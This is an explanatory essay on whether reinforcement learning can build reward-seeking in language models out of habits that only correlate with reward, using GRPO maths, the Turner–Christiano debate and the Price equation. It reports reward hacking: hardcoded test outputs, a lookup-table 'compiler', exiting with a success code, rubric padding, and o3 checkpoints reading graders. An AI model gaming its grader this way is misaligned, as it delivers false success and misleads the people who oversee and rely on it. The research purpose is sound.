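# Can reward-seeking be assembled gradually from heuristics that merely correlate with reward?

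## What are reward-seeking and reward-correlated heuristics?

Reward-seeking is a disposition that some language models acquire during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which an automatic process scores a model's answers and the scores determine how the model changes. A reward-seeking model represents the process that scores it and chooses actions based on what it believes that process rewards. A reward-correlated heuristic is a habit, such as rereading a calculation before answering, that tends to go with a high score, and a model can have it without any idea of scoring. Researchers disagree about whether reward-seeking can develop from such habits. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reward-seeking matters because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a model that does what its developers intend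 as long as the scoring process rewards the intended behaviour, but the two can behave differently once the scoring is faulty or absent.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on tasks whose answers a program can score, often with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, the program scores them, and an update raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. During that run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

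Practical versions of the rule include terms that keep any one step from going too far. Without them, the update for a single question, as Bay and Yearick (2026) write it in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, is

g = (1/G) Σᵢ Âᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),  where  Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here x is the question, G is the number of answers in the group, yᵢ is the i-th answer, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to nudge the model's parameters to make yᵢ more likely. Rᵢ is the reward, the number that the scoring program gave to yᵢ, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The advantage, Âᵢ, is the answer's score relative to the rest of its group. The training software weights each nudge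 by its advantage, averages the weighted nudges over the group, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction g.

Suppose a model attempts a programming problem eight times and two attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the update is zero. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight each question carries but keeps the comparison with the group's average.

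The same advantage applies to every token, or word fragment, in an answer, and the formula contains no term for why the answer scored well. If a passing program also has a long comment at the top, the update makes the comment more likely along with the code. Over many questions, the effects on such incidental features tend to cancel out, unless the features appear more often in the better answers than in the worse ones.

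The model normally doesn't see its reward. Liu and colleagues define the model's input at each step as the question plus whatever part of the answer it has already written. The training software uses the reward, Rᵢ, later, when it computes the update, so a model can go through an entire run without ever seeing its score. In *Reward Is Enough*, however, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put a model's earlier answers and their numerical scores into its next prompt, and found that the answers improved from round to round at inference time. A model can also find out a lot about how a task is scored without being shown its scores. Coding tasks in particular often include tests that the model can open.

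### Graders, exploits and reward hacking

A model's grader is the process that scores its output. DeepSeek-AI graded mathematics with a rule that checked the final answer, and code with a compiler and a set of test cases. For open-ended requests, it used reward models, which are separate networks trained to score answers. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers in which one was clearly better than the other.

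Developers can also have another language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines a setup in which the grading model marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria marked as met, a number between 0 and 1.

Nobody can directly measure whether an answer does what people wanted, so all these graders stand in for that. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats them as proxies for human intent and argues that training widens the gap between proxy and intent, because a stronger model finds more places where they differ. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend, and an exploit is one such route.

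*SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on long projects. The agents receive a written specification and a set of visible tests, while the researchers hold back further tests that combine the same features in realistic ways. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that consisted of a lookup table of memorised test inputs. It could pass the tests it had memorised but was useless as a compiler. Every leading agent in the study passed nearly all the visible tests, so the researchers measured reward hacking by how far the pass rate dropped on the held-back tests.

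### What counts as reward-seeking

By the definition that Højmark and colleagues use, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has some representation of its grader and its beliefs about what earns reward from that grader affect how it behaves. In practice, this means that if training on new documents changes what a reward-seeking model believes the grader rewards, its behaviour changes too. A high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for reward-seeking. Their experiments used the change in behaviour to measure reward-seeking, which increased over the course of one OpenAI training run.

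In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data below the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. A checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model (a copy saved at one point in training) reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

Reward-seeking comes in degrees and can depend on the setting. The same model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and rely on ordinary habits of politeness in conversation. The definition covers models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it for some other purpose, such as avoiding further modification, since the behaviour looks the same while a grader is present. It excludes systems that merely score well. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained by reinforcement learning went round in circles hitting targets for points and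 never finished the race. This is reward hacking, but nothing suggests the program represented a grader. Højmark and colleagues concede that the boundary is not sharp, because a model's awareness of its situation also comes in degrees.

Metagaming is a related term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. A model can metagame and then disregard the grader's preferences, so metagaming alone is not reward-seeking.

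### What counts as a reward-correlated heuristic

A reward-correlated heuristic tends to accompany high reward in training but does not involve representing reward as a goal. It is close to the "hitchhiker trait" described by Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, a property that training amplifies or suppresses although the reward does not target it. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and added to each question a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, agreeing with them coincided with reward often enough to become a habit, and the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

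Many such heuristics are harmless or useful. DeepSeek-AI observed that its model rechecked its own reasoning more often as training progressed, and that its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of self-checking in the model before that training, so reinforcement learning had an existing habit to build on. They also found that answers with more self-checking were not necessarily more accurate, so a habit that grows in training may not be useful.

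Reward hacking, reward-seeking and reward-correlated heuristics often occur together, but each can occur alone. A model might check its arithmetic because checking has gone with correct answers. Its designers welcome this heuristic, which makes no reference to a grader. Reward hacking can happen by luck. For example, a model trying to stop a program from crashing might insert a line that ends the program with a success code before any test has run. The grader would record a pass, even though the model had no habit of doing this and no view about the grader. Reward-seeking on its own looks like good work. A model facing an unfamiliar task might infer that the grader will reward correct, general code, and write it for that reason.

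A hack that a model first finds by luck can become a heuristic through repetition. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by the same researchers, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped and never reasons about reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the same distinction. It classes the rote habit of hardcoding answers to faulty test cases as reward hacking rather than reward-seeking.

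### A coding model with three habits

A coding model might learn three habits from reinforcement learning: writing code to fit the visible tests, looking for the script that scores its work, and padding its answers with whatever a rubric is likely to list.

If a visible test expects 17 for a certain input, a model with the habit of fitting the tests makes sure its code returns 17 for that input, adding a special case if necessary. The Qwen Team found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of one model's attempts at its training tasks.

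The model looks for the scoring script by listing the files in its folder before it edits anything and opening those with "test", "grade" or "eval" in their names. Højmark and colleagues report that some o3 checkpoints behaved similarly, searching for or reading the grader in up to a third of samples on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. A model can have this habit without thinking about reward, because files with such names often contain examples of the expected output, and a programmer with no interest in scores would open them too. It is still the closest of the three to reward-seeking, because it brings information about the grader into the model's input.

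When the model pads its explanation of a bug fix, it mentions security, edge cases and running time whether or not they matter. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical and scientific answers. Even with a strong grading model, training mainly improved completeness and scores on criteria for whether something is present. Judges working without a rubric found the trained model's answers less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and preferred the model from before training.

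Whether a habit correlates with reward depends partly on the environment. In the Qwen Team's tasks, after engineers had removed some known leaks, attempts that overfitted to visible tests succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution succeeded 72.3% of the time. But these figures pool easy and hard tasks, while the training update compares attempts at the same task. If a model overfits to visible tests mostly on hard tasks, the habit can have a below-average success rate overall and still raise the score on those tasks.

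Now suppose the same model had, instead of the three habits, a single general policy of working out what earns the score on any task and supplying it. An observer would have trouble telling the difference during training, because the model would still fit the visible tests where those tests decide the reward, open the scoring script when it has access, and pad its answers where a rubric rewards padding.

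The difference would show when the scoring changed. A model with the general policy would drop the special cases and write code that works in general if it learned that hidden tests decided the result, whereas the old habit would keep producing them. The model would also cut the padding if it learned that the grader deducts marks for length. On a task with no tests, script or rubric, such as agreeing on a delivery date by email, it would still try to work out who judges the result and what they look for, while the three habits would have little to respond to.

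### Must the policy appear whole?

Reward alone does not determine whether a training run will produce reward-seeking or heuristics that merely correlate with reward. As Redwood Research points out, a single goal that applies everywhere and a patchwork of narrower motivations can reach about the same score. Another difficulty is that the update rule can raise the probability only of answers the model has written. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it and does not automatically create thoughts about reward.

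That argument suggests the discovery-first claim that a complete reward-seeking computation must occur during training before the update can reinforce it. In a single attempt, the model would have to represent a grader, infer what the grader rewards and choose an answer on that basis. That attempt would also have to score better than the rest of its group.

The alternative hypothesis is gradual assembly. Training strengthens test-fitting, script-hunting and padding separately, because each correlates with reward, and the habits later merge into a disposition to do whatever the grader scores. The merger could happen through consolidation, in which one general circuit (a part of the network's computation with an identifiable function) replaces several special-purpose circuits. The dispute is over whether ordinary updates can build the general policy from parts that a model with the three habits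 already has, or whether the model must first find the whole policy by chance.

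## Must reward-seeking occur before training can reinforce it?

The discovery-first claim grew out of the reasoning in *Reward is not the optimization target*, though Turner's conclusion was narrower. He argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He counted an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chose reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward. His conclusion doesn't cover a model that pleases its grader as a means to something else. But if updates work the way he described, they would hinder that kind of reward-seeking too.

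### Turner's argument

In Turner's main example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. He suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because a press changes the agent's network. While the agent works, its network is processing the trash in front of it, so a press strengthens heuristics such as grabbing any trash in the centre of view. Later the agent learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner saw no reason why it would, because none of its past rewards came from acting on thoughts about the button, so those thoughts don't influence its behaviour.

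The argument has five premises:

1. An update strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded action.
2. An agent that puts trash in a can does so by means of computations about trash.
3. Reward for putting trash away therefore strengthens computations about trash.
4. Computations about reward grow only if they were already steering the agent's actions when the reward came.
5. Early in training, agents do not act on thoughts about reward.

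Together they lead to the discovery-first claim.

Turner considered the objection that an early agent might well think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it". He replied that an agent working in a blue room might equally think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it", yet nobody expects training to produce agents that care about blue walls. He also argued that if an agent scores only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

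Turner also conceded a point that weakens premise 4. Someone eating pizza might have one pattern of brain activity that predicts the pizza will be rewarding and another that moves the hand. Credit assignment, the process that determines which computations a reward strengthens, could connect the two into a "new motivational circuit". He thought this was only one of many possible directions for learning, because so many other things also correlate with reward. He wrote that the most direct way to become a reward optimizer was to already be making decisions for the sake of reward. He also suspected that updates work more easily along existing lines of thought. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

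A small calculation shows how much the concession matters. Suppose a network scores each action by adding up its active features, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the scores into probabilities with the standard softmax function. If fⱼ is the activity of feature j and wⱼ is the weight connecting it to the chosen action a, then

∂ log π(a) / ∂wⱼ = fⱼ (1 − π(a))

The weight appears on the right side of the equation only through π(a), the action's current probability. So a feature that is active but has no influence on the action (wⱼ = 0) can still gain influence when the action earns an above-average reward. With fⱼ = 1 and π(a) = 0.25, the nudge is 0.75 times the advantage. Connections deeper in a network follow a similar rule, in which the nudge depends on the activity coming in and on how much a change in the output would affect the answer. Training can therefore reinforce a thought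 about reward that doesn't yet influence any action, as long as the thought is present.

The same is true of the blue wall, if the network registers its colour. But over many rooms with different walls, training doesn't push the connection to blue in a consistent direction, whereas an accurate prediction of what earns reward would accompany the better action in every room. Turner similarly wrote that when training covers a broad mix of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task could reinforce thoughts about reward, while only its own task reinforces each task-specific habit. But he argued that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

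### The exchange with Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that for a system that understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He therefore expected gradient descent, the procedure that improves a network by small parameter changes, to select the reward-seeking policy over time. He added that one could more precisely consider "little fragments of policies", but he didn't think that changed anything. He also doubted that the agent would need lucky exploration, because completing the task and getting the reward will sometimes require different actions in ordinary training unless designers take extraordinary care over the reward signal.

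Christiano asked how, on Turner's account, the language model GPT-3 could have come to think about the meanings of words. If it began with only statistical associations between words, gradient descent had no thoughts about meaning to strengthen. Turner answered that learning to predict text is different because each example supplies the exact output wanted, while reinforcement learning only scores what the agent tried. He also edited his post, which had originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he wrote that this "is not true in general", and the revised version describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This weaker version of premise 1 allows for computations that were not there before.

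Turner's main reply was that Christiano had explained why a reward-seeking policy would do well, but not how training would produce one. He described an agent that learns to go right when the exit is on the right and not when a wall is there. To do this, it has to distinguish exits from walls, so the updates should build features for the layout of the maze. He saw no comparable reason for them to build features for the number in a reward register. This argument is persuasive for a maze, where the agent never has to consult the register, but less so for a coding model, because whether an answer passes can depend on what the scoring script checks, much as whether a move succeeds depends on where the walls are.

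Turner also argued that a capable agent could steer its own training. Suppose an agent has learned to like raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and a maze now contains a blueberry that gives 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change its preferences, it can avoid the blueberry, so no update will draw it towards blueberries. Steve Byrnes, another commenter, compared this to a person who avoids addictive drugs. The commenter jacob_cannell thought the example inconsistent, because an agent able to predict such updates could also predict the higher reward and would pursue it.

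Lukas Finnveden raised a difficulty that is closer to how developers train language models. When people rate a model's answers, the model can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which answer they will rate highest. It therefore cannot avoid the situations where reward and task completion differ, as it might if those situations were rare and extreme. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that features of training such as regularization (a pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions) can favour a policy that earns slightly less.

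Whether reward-seeking can be assembled gradually depends on the fragments that Christiano passed over. Comparing two finished policies shows which one training would favour if both were available, but not whether each fragment of the better policy would earn more reward than its alternatives when it appeared, alongside the habits the model had by then.

### Does the argument apply to language models?

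In September 2023, Turner added a note saying that his post is about model-free policy gradient methods. A model-free agent acts on tendencies built up by past rewards, while a model-based agent predicts the consequences of its options and chooses among them. Policy gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of actions. GRPO is one of these methods, so the note does not exclude the way developers now train language models.

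The writer Gwern Branwen has argued against Turner that the training method does not determine what kind of agent it produces. In his example, a network repeatedly chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and if the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling left until further training corrects it. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After the same kind of training, it responds to a switch by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then changing to the right one, even though its parameters are now frozen. A model-free method has therefore produced a policy that tracks reward, and because such a network can start from random parameters, training does not need to start with a finished reward-tracking strategy. However, this setup favors reward-seeking more than most language-model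 training does, because the network receives its rewards as input.

The other part of the objection is that language models may bring both planning and the concept of reward to reinforcement learning, because they are pretrained on text by people who plan, anticipate judgement and describe how developers train AI systems. A commenter made this objection in the discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Anthropic's Alignment Science and Interpretability teams, after another reader suggested that the experiment contradicted Turner.

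The teams invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented the biases as real. This alone did not make the model exploit them. A further phase of training reinforced the model for exploiting some of the biases, and it then exploited others that the phase had left out. The model's beliefs about its grader did not steer its answers until training connected the two, much as in Turner's concession about the motivational circuit. However, the teams set out to produce this result, and their documents openly discussed language models exploiting the biases. The experiment shows that the connection can form, but not how often it forms in ordinary training.

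By 2025, Turner had accepted the point about pretraining. He wrote that in 2022 he had not realised that language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward could occur early in training and be reinforced. He still predicted that ordinary training would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer in his sense.

Premise 5 therefore can't be relied on for language models. This supports the discovery-first view as much as the opposing one, because a pretrained model may write out a complete reward-seeking thought, as the o3 checkpoint did when it gave an even number to suit a grader, and an update can reinforce that thought directly. Gradual assembly matters when the complete thought is too rare to appear in training, or appears but earns no more reward than the model's usual behavior.

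### Three readings of the claim

"Reward-seeking must occur before training can reinforce it" can mean at least three things:

- **The whole thought.** Some sampled answer must contain the complete reward-seeking computation.
- **A useful precursor.** Some sampled answer must contain a part of that computation that pays by itself, such as opening the scoring script.
- **A paying path.** A series of small parameter changes must lead from the starting model to a reward-seeking one, with each change raising the expected reward.

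The GRPO update formula seems to support the whole-thought reading, since an answer the model never wrote contributes nothing to the sum, however well it would have scored. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a local procedure because it modifies behaviour in the situations that the current model reaches. As a result, the model learns nothing from questions on which all its answers fail, a problem that *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) calls "exploration stagnation".

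Rare answers get slightly more reinforcement than absent ones. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), the expected reinforcement of a token with a positive advantage is proportional to its current probability. Whether a rare answer is reinforced therefore depends partly on the size of the run. DeepSeek-AI's run produced about 5.3 million answers. A kind of thought that appeared once in 10,000 answers would have occurred around 530 times, while one that appeared once in a billion would almost certainly not have occurred at all.

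A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability above zero, so behaviour that seems never to occur is usually just too rare to see. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes having a nonzero probability from being within practical reach. It counts a question as within a model's practical reach when at least one of n sampled answers passes, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if each answer passes with probability p. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) analyses how the number of training steps needed depends on the starting probability of a correct answer. If that probability shrinks no faster than a power of the answer's length, the number of steps also grows no faster than a power of the length. If the model is hardly better than uniform guessing, the number may grow exponentially. A long chain of reasoning about a grader would be practically out of reach for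 a model that had to find it by uniform guessing.

### How an update changes answers the model never wrote

The formula describes only the direct push. A model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. For a small step of size η, and in the same notation, the change for an unsampled answer y′ to some question x′ is approximately

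Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ (η/G) Σᵢ Âᵢ ⟨∇ log π(y′ | x′), ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product. It is positive when the nudges that would make y′ and yᵢ more likely point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are perpendicular. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a related formula, by Ren and Sutherland, for how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. In that formula, a matrix called the empirical neural tangent kernel measures the overlap. The matrix is too large to compute directly for a model with billions of parameters, so nobody can simply read from it which habits will strengthen which others.

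A toy example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a single parameter, w, sets how far a coding model relies on test-related files. On task A, it can either copy an expected value from a visible test or work from the description alone. The log-odds of copying are w, which starts at 0, so the model copies half the time. Task B has no visible tests, only a scoring script in another folder. The log-odds of opening the script are w − 6.9, so the model initially opens it in about one attempt in 1,000. Developers then train the model only on task A, where copying earns reward. By the time it copies in 98% of attempts, w has reached 4 and the model opens the script in about 5% of attempts at task B. The chance that at least one attempt in a group of 16 opens the script rises from under 2% to more than half. If opening it earns more reward, the next update on task B can reinforce it directly.

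This example assumes that the two acts share a parameter, and it works partly because they belong to different tasks. The probabilities of the answers to a single question sum to 1, so a rare answer competes with common ones. *Beyond the Sampled Token* points out that when an update makes a failed token less likely, most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

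Real training runs do reach successes that weren't visible at the start. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems for which none of a model's first eight answers was correct, as the model trained with a method that doesn't need recorded solutions. By the end, the model had produced at least one correct answer to about 65% of them. Some of this is luck, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and the count of problems solved at least once can only go up.

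Because tasks share parameters, training on one can also make a behaviour too rare for later training to reinforce. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), training a model to follow instructions made it open fewer mathematics answers with step-by-step work and answer directly more often. Even the best of many attempts got worse, and later mathematics training had less variation in reward to learn from. Training on ordinary coding tasks might similarly make reasoning about graders more or less common.

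### What gradual assembly still has to show

A complete reward-seeking thought need not occur before training can make it more likely, because training can raise the probability of an answer the model has never written until it is common enough to reinforce. The claim that some part of reward-seeking must occur first is nearly right. If all sampled answers get the same reward, the reward can't reinforce one over another, and a part of reward-seeking that earns reward by itself is the most obvious thing for training to strengthen. But the rewarded act need not be part of reward-seeking, since reinforcing it could strengthen reward-seeking as a side effect, and pretraining may have supplied some parts before any reward was given.

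The most defensible reading is that the intermediate stages on the way to reward-seeking must themselves increase reward. On average, a small enough update moves the parameters in a direction that raises expected reward, apart from the effects of the restraining terms that practical versions of the algorithm add. Chance variation in the samples can produce updates that leave expected reward unchanged or slightly lower it, but it is a poor explanation for a long series of coordinated changes. This reading doesn't require a complete reward-seeking thought at the start, so it is compatible with gradual assembly, though the intermediate stages might not increase reward.

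*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a model that has to choose the right operation at each step but is rewarded only for the final answer. If the model starts out choosing correctly often enough, the correct choice keeps an advantage throughout training and the model learns it. If it starts out worse, wrong chains that sometimes reach the right answer earn more reward, and training settles on those.

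A half-formed ability to read graders could run into the same problem. Suppose visible tests decide the score on half of a model's tasks and hidden tests decide it on the rest. Code fitted to the visible tests passes 100% of the first kind and 40% of the second, while general code passes 60% of both. A model that always fits the visible tests averages 70%. A model that reads the scoring script correctly and chooses accordingly averages 80%, but if it misjudges the script 40% of the time, it averages 68%, less than if it had never read the script. In this example, choosing by grader scores higher than always fitting the visible tests only when the model reads the script correctly more than two-thirds of the time. If visible tests decided every score, choosing by grader would never score higher.

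Other benefits could get the model past that point. Opening scoring scripts may increase reward before the model can judge what kind of grader it faces, because the scripts contain sample outputs, and the practice may make its judgement more accurate. How much training strengthens such a habit depends on how closely the habit correlates with reward. Proponents of gradual assembly therefore have to identify stages like this that increase reward in realistic training. They also have to show that a single judgement about what the grader rewards comes to control the resulting skills, since a model could become very good at reading scripts, fitting tests and padding its explanations and still have three separate habits.

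## How does training strengthen a heuristic that only correlates with reward?

Training can strengthen a heuristic that earns no reward by itself, as long as answers that use it tend to score better than answers that don't. Soubki and colleagues derived a formula for the size of this effect and found that it was the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. In their version, the population is the set of a model's possible answers, and each training update corresponds to a generation.

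### The Price equation for training

The derivation uses three quantities. The trait score, s(x, y), measures how strongly answer y to question x shows a trait. For the habit of fitting visible tests, it could be 1 if the answer fits them and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level, T, is the average trait score of the model's answers across all questions. The weight, ω(x, y), is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, so a weight of 1.2 means the update made the answer 20% more likely.

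Let E stand for an average over the old model's answers. The new probabilities have to sum to 1, so the weights average 1, or E[ω] = 1. An average over the new model's answers equals a weighted average over the old model's answers, so the new trait level is E[ωs′], where s′ is the trait score after the update. If Δs = s′ − s, the change in the trait level is

ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s]

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]

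ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The last line follows because the covariance of ω and s is E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], and E[ω] = 1.

The covariance, or selection term, is positive when the update makes answers with the trait more likely relative to answers without it. The second part, the transmission term, measures changes in the trait score of the same answer. In biology, according to *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, selection is the change due to some parents having more offspring than others, and transmission is the change due to offspring not perfectly resembling their parents.

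The transmission term is zero for a trait that an observer can read from the text of an answer. For example, code that fits the visible tests fits them whichever checkpoint wrote it. The term can be large for a trait inside the network, because a feature that was strongly active when the old model processed an answer may be only weakly active when the new model processes the same answer.

### A worked example

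Suppose a coding model has eight equally likely answers to a problem. Four of them fit the visible tests, and three of those four pass. One of the other four also passes. An update multiplies the probability of each passing answer by 1.2 and each failing answer by 0.8.

The update raises the habit of test-fitting from 50% of the probability to (3 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 8 = 55%. The equation gives the same increase, since E[ωs] is 0.55 and E[ω]E[s] is 0.5, which makes the covariance 0.05. The weights depend only on whether an answer passed, so nothing rewards the habit itself. If two answers in each group had passed, the habit would have stayed at 50%. If only one test-fitting answer and three of the others had passed, it would have fallen to 45%.

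Half of the answers in this example pass, so GRPO gives each passing answer an advantage of +1 and each failing answer an advantage of −1. Each weight equals 1 + 0.2 × the advantage, so the habit rises by 0.2 times its covariance with the advantage.

If each further update raised the probability of the passing answers relative to the failing ones by the same factor, the habit's frequency would rise from 55% to about 60% and then 64%. It would never exceed 75%, because three of the four passing answers have the habit.

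A habit can covary with reward whether or not it causes success. Writing code to fit the visible tests might make the code pass, or the model might do it mostly when it has understood the problem, in which case the understanding could explain the success. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, whom Soubki and colleagues cite, began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

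The covariance is also with the equation's weights, not with reward, and the two can differ in a neural network. Because tasks share parameters, practice at copying from visible tests can make a model more likely to open a scoring script on another task. The selection term includes this change even if opening the script has never earned reward. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) warns that not every covariance describes selection, although a covariance can represent every kind of selection. A positive selection term therefore shows that training made answers with a habit more common, but not that it did so because they scored well.

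### Traits that the reward did not target

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a policy simple enough to calculate exactly, a table of 512 questions with 16 possible answers each, all equally likely at the start. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward, and either had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, then trained the policy for 2,000 GRPO updates. Reward rose the same way in every version. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, but it could not spread if no answer had it to begin with.

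The reward ignored the trait by design, so this is a clear case of a property spreading through correlation alone. The match between the equation and the measured trait level is less informative, because the equation follows from the definitions and has to match when the probabilities are exact. For a language model, researchers have to estimate the covariance from a sample of answers, and the language-model experiments tested whether such estimates are accurate enough to be useful.

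In the arithmetic experiment, a small model learned to follow other people's suggestions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on four-option questions with suggestions that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and did another set of runs without suggestions. Each run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions that the model answered eight times. The researchers repeated each condition three times. To measure how strongly the model followed suggestions, they tested it on 512 other questions, asking each one with two different wrong suggestions. They calculated how much more often the model chose a wrong option when it was suggested than when the other wrong option was suggested. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores suggestions and 1 for a model that always copies them.

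The models acquired the habit when the suggestions were right at least half the time, but the effect was near zero at the end of training when suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, or were absent. The estimated change in each condition was within 0.033 of the measured change. The test suggestions were worded differently from those in training, so the models had not just learned to respond to particular phrases.

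The habit probably appeared at 50% and not at 25% because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so copying a suggestion beats guessing only if suggestions are right more often than that. A model that could already do the sums reliably would need more accurate suggestions before copying increased its reward. In this experiment, unlike in the table, the habit also helps to cause reward, because copying a correct suggestion produces a correct answer. The habit then carries over to questions where it produces only errors.

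### Features inside the network

The third experiment tracked traits that can't be seen in the answers. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, for 20 updates, each using 32 questions with eight answers per question. The traits were features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components. From the 32,768 features at one layer, they chose the five that correlated most positively with correct answers before training, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers above that one, so the features' response to a given answer could not change and the transmission term was zero.

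The features that started with a positive correlation generally became more active and those with a negative correlation less active, while the other five stayed close to their initial levels overall. Across three runs, the estimated and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98. The features' activity levelled off after about three to five updates, but the share of correct answers in training kept rising, from 16% over the first three batches to 63% over the last three.

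The researchers measured the features' correlation with correctness only before training, so the features may have stopped correlating with it later. Or most answers may already have shown the features as much as successful answers did, as with the test-fitting habit when it approaches 75%. In either case, a habit that grows quickly at the start of training doesn't necessarily keep growing as the model improves.

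When the researchers trained all the layers instead, the size of transmission averaged 55% of the size of the measured change for the five positively correlated features, but only 2% for the five negatively correlated ones. For one feature, selection raised average activity by about 0.10 over the first three updates, because answers that activated the feature became more common. But transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because the feature responded less strongly to the same answers, so its average activity fell overall. Fresh samples of answers confirmed that the two effects had opposite signs in all three runs.

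### Why an early lead grows

If two habits earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start can pull further ahead. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, calls this a rich-get-richer effect and demonstrates it with a policy that chooses among three actions. Two of them earn the same reward and the third earns less. Training adjusts one softmax score, or logit, for each action. On average, an update changes the logit of action i in proportion to

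wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where wᵢ is the action's probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward of the whole policy. The two better actions have the same advantage, rᵢ − r̄, but the more probable one comes up more often and so gets a bigger push. It then comes up more often still.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that the ratio w₁/w₂ between the weights of two equally good options keeps growing under this rule. Its logarithm is the difference between the two logits, which grows at a rate proportional to (w₁ − w₂)(r − r̄), where r is the reward both options earn. The rate is positive as long as the first option is more common and the policy still sometimes chooses something worse.

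Suppose a coding model fits the visible tests in 20% of its attempts, reasons about what the grader checks in 2%, and fails in the other 78%. The first two approaches always pass. Under this rule, by the time failures have fallen to about 3%, the model fits the tests in about 96% of attempts and reasons about the grader in about 1%, so the ratio between the two has grown from ten to one to about ninety to one. Reasoning about the grader first rises to nearly 3% and then declines, even though it always earns as much reward as fitting the tests.

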